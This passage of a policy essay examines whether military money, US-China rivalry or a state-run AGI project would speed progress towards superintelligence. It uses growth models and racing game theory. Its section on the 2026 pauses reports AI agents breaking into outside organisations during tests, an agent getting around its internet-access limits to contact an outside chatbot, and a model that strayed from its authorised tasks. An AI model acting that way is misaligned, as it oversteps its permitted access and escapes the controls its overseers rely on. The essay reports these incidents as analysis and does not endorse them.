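Here m is the resources that money buys, such as chips and electricity. Doubling A requires the total effort, E, to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which takes time proportional to E^(1−r)/m. Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, whatever the value of m. This ratio is 0.89 when r is 1.2, so progress speeds up, and 1.19 when r is 0.8, so progress slows down.

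The table shows the length of each doubling in months, if the first one takes a year at the original level of funding.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1.2, twice the money | r = 0.8 | r = 0.8, twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Third | 9.5 | 4.8 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 4.2 | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 3.8 | 24.0 | 12.0 |

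Doubling the money halves every number in a column. But when r is 0.8, the fifth doubling of capability takes 12 months even with twice the money, as long as the first takes without it. When r is 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 110 months, when the equation gives infinite capability. Twice the money brings that forward to 55 months.

Military contracts are much smaller than that. If a defence ministry raised m by 1%, a 12-month doubling would take about four days less. The explosion would arrive about one month sooner, after just over nine years, if r were 1.2, and would still not happen if r were 0.8.

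More elaborate models have the same threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurs only if a measure of the returns to research exceeds 1, meaning that better AI systems more than make up for the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Otherwise, growth eventually slows or settles at a steady rate.

### Where the illustration fails

The illustration probably exaggerates the effect of money. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a similar model in which AI labour equals compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency. In his equation, compute speeds up progress much as m does here, but with diminishing returns, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of compute, for example, doubling compute makes progress only 41% faster. To double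 the pace, a ministry would have to buy four times as much compute, and that many chips might not be available at any price.

The illustration also sets no minimum time for a round of improvement. With r at 1.2, the 51st doubling would take about a day. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can shrink towards zero. An AI system can rewrite some of its supporting software in seconds, but designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and replacing the current generation of chip-making machines could take decades. He shows that if every round takes at least some fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however much each round adds.

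In the path Ord finds plausible, automation first makes progress faster and faster. Once the rounds of improvement reach their minimum length, growth settles at a high but steady percentage rate, then levels off near some limit, which could come from chips, algorithms or a lack of training data. Military money might help AI reach the fast phase sooner, or raise a limit on hardware, but it could not remove every limit. Ord also warns that steady growth at ten times today's pace would be dangerous even without a mathematical singularity.

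Equations of this kind can fit the past well and still leave out whatever will stop the growth, and this has misled people before. In 1960, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. By that date, population growth had been slowing for decades.

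The illustration treats r as fixed, though money might change it, and this is perhaps its most important weakness. Paying for better research tools could raise r by making later discoveries easier, while preventing laboratories from sharing results could lower it, because more of them would repeat the same work. If r is close to 1, these effects matter more than the size of the budget. Suppose a ministry doubled the budget but its secrecy rules lowered r from 1.05 to 0.95. Progress would be faster at first, but each doubling would take about 4% longer than the last, instead of about 3% less time.

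Nobody knows r well enough to plan around this. Ord argues that measuring the returns to research over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because an explosion depends on how the returns behave later. If progress sped up for two years after a large military investment, it would still be unclear whether an explosion had begun or the money had bought a temporary increase in speed.

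### Battlefield data

Armed forces have some data that money can't easily buy elsewhere. Ukraine's drone crews have filmed a great deal of combat since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and no civilian company could have collected anything like it. Developers can use this footage to train a system to recognise a partly hidden vehicle through smoke, or to keep following a target when jamming cuts the radio link. The footage is much less likely to help a model write better software or design an experiment, the skills that speed up AI research.

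Some combat tasks are useful for training AI because their results are easy to check. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that progress may stall on tasks where it can't. A drone attack usually gives a clear result, because the drone hits the target or misses, but a campaign plan is hard to check because nobody can fight the same war again with a different plan. Ender's Foundry, the simulation project in Hegseth's strategy, could let an AI system practise the same battle thousands of times, but the system might learn how to exploit mistakes in the simulator instead of how to fight.

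Much of the Pentagon's data is more ordinary. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) describes a CDAO effort covering 800 data sources. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and moves supplies for the US military, handles roughly 13 billion transactions. It wants to use AI to predict shortages of parts that can take two to five years to obtain. Such predictions would be very useful to mechanics waiting for parts, but large retailers have similar data.

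The data is also hard to combine. Courtney explains that a Navy model trained on sonar recordings is no use to the Army without Army data, which may have different labels, formats and access rules. Secrecy is another obstacle to improving frontier AI with military data. A laboratory could not normally use classified recordings to train a model sold to the public, so any improvement would stay in a separate military version.

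### Demand for reliability

Military demand for reliable systems could help frontier AI more than the data could, much as the Air Force's demand for dependable missile chips helped manufacturers in the 1960s. Reliability matters for AI research because long tasks give errors many chances to occur. An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. If military customers pushed laboratories to make that improvement, they could bring automated AI research closer even though they paid for very little of it.

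However, businesses also want AI agents that can work for hours without a serious mistake, and they pay much more. The Pentagon would only make a difference if it insisted on a higher standard than businesses do, and its leaders have recently put speed first. According to Hegseth's strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out its own plans for responsible AI, which include better testing. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete. In February, the team responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until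 August 2025.

The services also disagree on how much evidence of reliability is enough. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance. If the Air Force had tested and certified it, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. The supplier would have to prove the system again from scratch.

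## Does rivalry between states make AI laboratories move faster?

Fear of China has changed how US politicians talk about AI, and it has probably made them less willing to regulate it. It is harder to tell whether this fear also makes laboratories work faster, because they would compete with each other for customers and researchers even if China had no AI industry. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training while Chinese laboratories carried on, which offers a partial test.

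### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument for racing before they attack it. In their sense, a state races if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. It avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow down its rivals. They find four premises behind the view that a state, usually the United States, should do this:

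1. AGI, or something about as powerful, is technically possible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all the others.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing already, or is likely to start.

If any one of these is missing, the hurry is hard to justify. If AGI is fifty years away, a lead of a few months today hardly matters. If coming second is merely expensive, as it was for countries that adopted electricity late, a state need not take enormous risks to come first. And if nobody else is racing, it has time to be careful.

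Some supporters of racing also think it is good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make its systems safe, whereas a country level with its rival cannot stop at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that he assumed the US government would want to use its lead this way, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of that.

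Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a game between two states. The table shows what one state gets from each outcome, first according to supporters of racing and then according to the two philosophers.

| Outcome | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

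On the supporters' numbers, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory of two sensible choices producing a result that neither side wants.

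Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of the numbers. They lower the value of a mutual race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and the loss of human control over AI. For example, if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to learn from it. They also lower the value of racing alone, because a lead in AI may not be decisive and a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

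They correctly conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In their own column of payoffs, racing still never does worse than holding back. Both yield 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. A state that was unsure what its rival would do, and thought it could not influence it, would still race.

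Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. The United States would then get 1 by racing. If it held back, it would get 3 multiplied by the probability that China also held back, so holding back would be better whenever that probability was above one third. The two philosophers warn that only the order of their numbers means anything, so one third is not a real threshold. But the calculation does show that the strength of their argument depends on how much Washington's choice would influence Beijing's.

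### The security dilemma

Beijing has good reason to watch closely because of what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. If the United States builds more data centres because it fears falling behind, Chinese officials can see the buildings, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions, searching for weaknesses in Chinese networks or training a superintelligence. If they assume the worst and build more data centres themselves, the United States has more reason to fear falling behind.

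Rivals are particularly likely to misjudge each other's progress in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise. Two governments with the same evidence could each conclude that the other was ahead. Kania described a fear of this sort in the PLA, which worried about a "generational gap".

A security dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, so only an enforceable agreement can help. In a security dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable information about the other side might be enough to prevent a race. The revised payoffs are on the border between the two, because a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back.

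### How rivals trade safety for speed

The best-known mathematical model of such a race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

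A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the teams don't care who wins. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have chosen the same safety level s, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so the expected gain is 0.01 × s. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where that team wins, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

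Neither team has gained anything by this. Each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed at complete safety.

If the enmity falls to 0.5, winning instead of losing is worth only half as much, so the expected gain from the same cut is 0.005 × s. This is never more than the loss of 0.005, so neither team has a reason to cut safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

These results depend heavily on what the teams know. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster for two teams with µ = 1.

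| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. With enmity at 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability, so a team at 0.2 takes almost no precautions. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3. To overtake it, the other team would have to abandon safety altogether, which would make disaster certain and be no better than losing.

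The risk rises when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing their own strength. Once they know that, finding out about the other side makes no difference at enmity 1 and lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in the milder case, so the table does not quite support the conclusion that governments should avoid spying on each other's laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant even of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models constantly and publish the scores, so ignorance probably no longer limits the risk.

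The number of competitors also matters. With five teams, enmity at 0.5 and no knowledge, the risk is 60%, higher than for two teams at full enmity. Several companies that merely dislike losing to each other can therefore be more dangerous than two hostile states.

The model does not represent time, so it cannot show that rivalry brings powerful AI any sooner. It shows how rivals might give up safety to get ahead, assuming that doing so always helps. It also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that the teams cannot make agreements. An objection published in Lawfare is that no one can win a military AI race, because dangerous capabilities keep accumulating with no finish line and competitors quickly copy what the leader knows. If that is right, a laboratory that sacrifices safety for a lead may not keep it for long.

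### Is China racing to superintelligence?

US officials present China as the main competitor in AI. The intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable rival in the field, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030.

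A 2017 plan from China's State Council, published five years before ChatGPT, had already set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The goal is good evidence that China wants to be ahead in AI. But China could reach it with better factory robots and wider use of AI in hospitals, so the goal is poor evidence that China is trying to build a superintelligence before anyone else.

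China's military ambitions for AI mostly concern using it rather than developing it. The articles on "intelligentized" warfare that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed are about autonomous weapons and faster decisions. Public evidence about the PLA's use of language models also suggests that it adapts models others have built, which makes it a customer of frontier AI, much like the Pentagon. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science had turned an openly available model from the US company Meta into a tool for military intelligence. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that releases its models openly.

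Many US officials think this distinction matters less in China because of military-civil fusion, a policy of getting civilian companies and universities to share their technology with the armed forces. They have a point, because if a Chinese company built an AGI, the PLA would probably have access to it before long. But the PLA's likely access does not show that the Chinese state has told anyone to build one.

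China's civilian plans give little sign of such an instruction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore ways of developing it. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state attempt at AGI would require.

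Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, is a persistent critic of the idea that China is racing. In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and think current methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. Rendall and colleagues quote another piece in which he concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, but add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

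Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a real race to involve heavy government investment, laboratories that guard their models and researchers who cannot easily move between rival countries. In 2025 they saw little of this. The Pentagon's request for its AI Arsenal has since made the evidence look somewhat less favourable to their view.

These sceptics are less independent of each other than the number of publications suggests. The 2026 paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article. They could all be right, but a mistake in his reading of Chinese sources would affect most of their case.

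Some newer evidence also fits their view less well. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wanted every department to at least double in size so that the company could play a leading part in developing AGI, and that its competitor Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a share listing on the same goal. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was speaking of AI that improves itself as a plain idea. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

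Chinese officials also speak of rivalry. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior official described AI as the main battleground of the competition with the United States. This makes it hard to argue that the idea of a race is an American invention, although the official was speaking about AI in general.

China's leaders have also become more open about the dangers. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, but an official journal would be unlikely to publish it if the leadership thought superintelligence was science fiction.

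On balance, the premise that China is racing to superintelligence as a matter of state policy looks false for 2026. Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones, but officials in Washington may find it hard to tell the difference. The weaker premise, that China is likely to start racing, is harder to dismiss. Even the sceptics think China might start if it became convinced that the United States was racing, and it could then build on the work of Chinese companies.

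### Inventing a technology or spreading it

A state may not need to invent the best AI first to beat its rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes the historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks that the biggest gains come from technologies with uses across the whole economy, and that these gains go to the country that spreads them most widely. Many other accounts attribute a country's rise to its dominance of the new industries of its day.

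One of Ding's examples is the period before the First World War, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Germany had the most impressive new industry, in chemicals. American industry was not clearly ahead in scientific research, but it had many ordinary engineers who could apply machine tools and standardised parts in one trade after another. Ding attributes America's rise largely to these engineers, and he stresses that such changes take decades.

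If AI follows the same pattern, reaching a new level of capability six months early is worth far less than training a million people to use the previous level well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Allan Dafoe for the related view that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* offers some recent market evidence: a batch of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading US models, at about a tenth of the price. When good models are that cheap, the advantage depends on how well people use them.

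Chinese policy already resembles Ding's advice. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who concentrate on deep domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. The Trump administration has moved in the same direction, at least in its rhetoric. Transformer quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defining victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Competition to sell chips and software abroad can be fierce, but winning it depends more on reliable products and low prices than on building the first superintelligence.

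Ding's history might not apply to AI that does AI research. New machine tools changed an economy only after thousands of workshops had adopted them and machinists had been trained to use them. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for outside adoption. If the returns to that research are high enough for an intelligence explosion, the inventor's advantage could grow before diffusion matters. Otherwise, Ding's argument holds, and rushing at the frontier is mostly wasted effort as a national strategy.

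### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

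OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

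Between these two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to control its pace. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, although his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Two days after the essay, Trump wrote on social media that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Chinese laboratories did not slow down. According to Mint, some of their engineers thought the danger was remote and that they were still months or more behind the Americans.

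OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, so rivalry with China does not bind companies as tightly as the prisoner's dilemma implies. But we can learn little about weaker versions of the claim from such short pauses. If Chinese laboratories were six months behind, a two-week pause would use up about 8% of the lead, or less if other work continued. Amodei accepts that there is a limit, writing in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead Chinese ones. A real test would be a pause long enough for Chinese laboratories to catch up, which nobody has tried.

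The companies also had strong reasons to stop that had nothing to do with geopolitics. Their models had attacked other organisations' computers, which is bad for business and may be illegal. OpenAI lost weeks of training and a product launch because it had not contained its agents well enough, so better precautions might have made it faster. Armstrong and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, in which less safety always improves a team's score.

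Commercial competition can explain most of the hurry that remains. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and they did not wait for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A laboratory that stops for two months is likely to lose customers to those two companies long before it loses anything to DeepSeek. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its own promise to pause. Semafor reported that it would no longer stop for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further, arguing that the race to AGI is between US companies, which use China to justify it.

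Companies do cite China in arguments about regulation. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's response to the Trump administration's request for comments on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and used it to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer also reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, though one official decided this was a sales pitch.

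Politicians from both parties have taken up the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Democratic and Republican senators on the need to beat China, and a House Republican who called the competition an arms race. The paper argues that this framing has led Washington to sacrifice regulation. It is hard to know how many of these politicians would have opposed regulation anyway, since some have always disliked it and others represent districts that want data centres.

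Rivalry between states probably matters most because it can block a rule that would slow all AI laboratories equally. Fear of China can keep them all moving fast in this way even if it adds little to the speed of any one of them. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so several might welcome such a rule, but only a government can impose it on companies that would rather not follow it. The rule would remove the commercial reason for haste inside the United States, and the strongest remaining objection would be that Chinese laboratories could catch up. Trump's reply to the calls for a slower pace was close to this objection.

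Qian found that many people in Washington wanted stricter limits on chip exports and on copying US models, believing that a larger lead would make the United States feel secure enough to slow down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Tests had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks the fear is largely psychological. If she is right, the United States could double its lead and still feel too insecure to slow down.

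## Would a state-run project reach superintelligence sooner?

Some have proposed that the US government run an AGI project itself to get a larger lead over China. Such a project could probably train a much larger model sooner than any one company could, by pooling computers that companies already own. But secrecy might slow the research, and private spending has grown so much that public money would add only a few months. By late 2026 the United States had no such project.

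### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

The Commission was vaguer about the method. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes long-term contracts and funding for leading AI companies. According to a news report quoted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, the Commission gave no specific investment strategy. Contracts alone would leave the companies separate and competing, whereas the US Army built the bomb under a single program.

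Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who argued that a lead would allow time for safety, predicted a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected it to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the state much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He also expected Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

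Security was one of his main reasons. He thought no private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. He also thought elected governments, not chief executives, should command something so powerful, though he admitted he was not confident the government would be competent.

Several of Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have done well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, who credits him with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that traditional software firms would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The last of these is easier to demonstrate on exams than on a whole research project. Aschenbrenner also started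 an investment fund based on his views about AI. The fund made enormous gains, then lost something like $35 billion in July 2026.

His forecast of a government project could still come true, but there was little sign of it by the end of November 2026. He expected people in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and to ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Some politicians are now frightened, but they want a different response. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the companies, but his reason in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) is that their owners have too much power, not that the companies are too slow.

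### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. In *Executive Order 14363* (2025), he told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

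The Energy Department demonstrated its Genesis Mission platform in July 2026 with a pre-recorded video. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway through which researchers choose a frontier model and start work without waiting for a purchase order. In this respect the department is a customer of the AI laboratories, like the Pentagon. At the same event it announced awards to 278 research teams. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

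Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI. He described the mission as "AI for something", meaning science and engineering. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) gives its goal as doubling the productivity of American research and development within a decade. An AGI project would instead devote most of its computers to trying to build one very general system, probably in much less than a decade.

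The mission could still help frontier AI indirectly, for example through its work on chip design. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) also point to a provision in a 2025 budget law that gave the department $150 million for AI models, including "self-improving" ones. Although that term recalls Good's machine, the applications they mention are chip design and new energy technologies, and $150 million is tiny by the standards of frontier AI.

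Funding is the mission's main problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that an executive order cannot create it. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress refused, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November included at most about $468 million for related work. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help.

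Congress will not provide $1.2 billion for Genesis, so it seems far from spending trillions on AGI. Aschenbrenner would probably answer that in February 2020 Congress also seemed far from spending trillions on Covid, but it approved that spending a few weeks later.

### How large could a national project get?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what a state-run project might achieve if the US government pooled private companies' computers and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on earlier national projects. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's spending reached about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion.

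In the main calculation, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. Each dollar buys chips capable of 22 billion operations per second in the first year, and 30% more each year after that. The project then runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the rate. This gives a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

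From a projection of Nvidia's sales, they also estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They say these would allow about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Under the speed assumptions of their first calculation, the total would be a little under 2 × 10^29, which matches their headline figure. The headline figure is roughly 500 times the largest training run known at the time and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4.

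Berg and Ho thought a state-run project could carry out a training run with 500 times the compute of the largest run of early 2025 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so a run of that size would otherwise happen in the second half of 2029.

About half of the time saved would come from pooling the companies' computers alone, which would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five, equivalent to about a year of growth. The rest seems to depend on putting a larger share of the computers into a single run, during which they could not serve customers or test new ideas.

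Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could get this by giving the project first claim on new gas plants that companies were already planning. But 27 million H100s in 2025 servers, with cooling, would need about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho's estimate is lower because it assumes that newer chips do the same work with much less electricity, and because it is reduced to reflect chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. A chip at that speed can still draw most of its full power, so the project could need considerably more than 7.4 gigawatts.

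Private spending has changed the comparison since then.

| Spending | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Genesis-related work in the Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 | 0.5 |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP | 244 |
| Capital spending planned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for 2026 | 725 |

Four companies therefore planned to spend almost as much in 2026 as the imagined project would spend in three years. If the government added $244 billion a year, the total would rise by about a third. With compute growing fourfold a year, a third more equals about two and a half months of growth. Even if only half of the companies' money went on AI, the government's contribution would equal about four and a half months. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a sudden order of that size would raise the price of chips.

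A state can make competing companies combine their computers, which an investor can't easily do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US president might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential goods. The government could in effect stop private frontier training by taking most of the available chips, without nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the courts or Congress would allow this.

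Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of most advanced chips. Engineers also need to test their methods at intermediate sizes before they risk a very large training run, and those tests take time whatever the budget. A model trained with 500 times more compute would probably be much more capable, but it might not be superintelligent.

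### Would secrecy slow the research?

The project Aschenbrenner describes might be slow because its security rules would make it harder to recruit researchers. He expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure rooms and less freedom to leave. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign nationals, and some of them would not get a security clearance. Others would refuse to accept these conditions when they could earn as much elsewhere.

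Secrecy would also make work harder for those who stayed. A better training method reduces the hardware that a rival needs, so the government would want to protect it like a weapon design. According to a comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Aschenbrenner thinks the researchers who know such methods would have to join the secret project too. Classified projects usually limit what each team knows so that one spy cannot learn everything. A researcher whose training run keeps failing might therefore never hear that another team has already solved the same problem.

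Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. With several companies, one can try a method the others have rejected. A single project might spend heavily on the wrong method, as DARPA did with expert systems. It could avoid this by paying for several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, but its managers would have to keep funding approaches they did not believe in.

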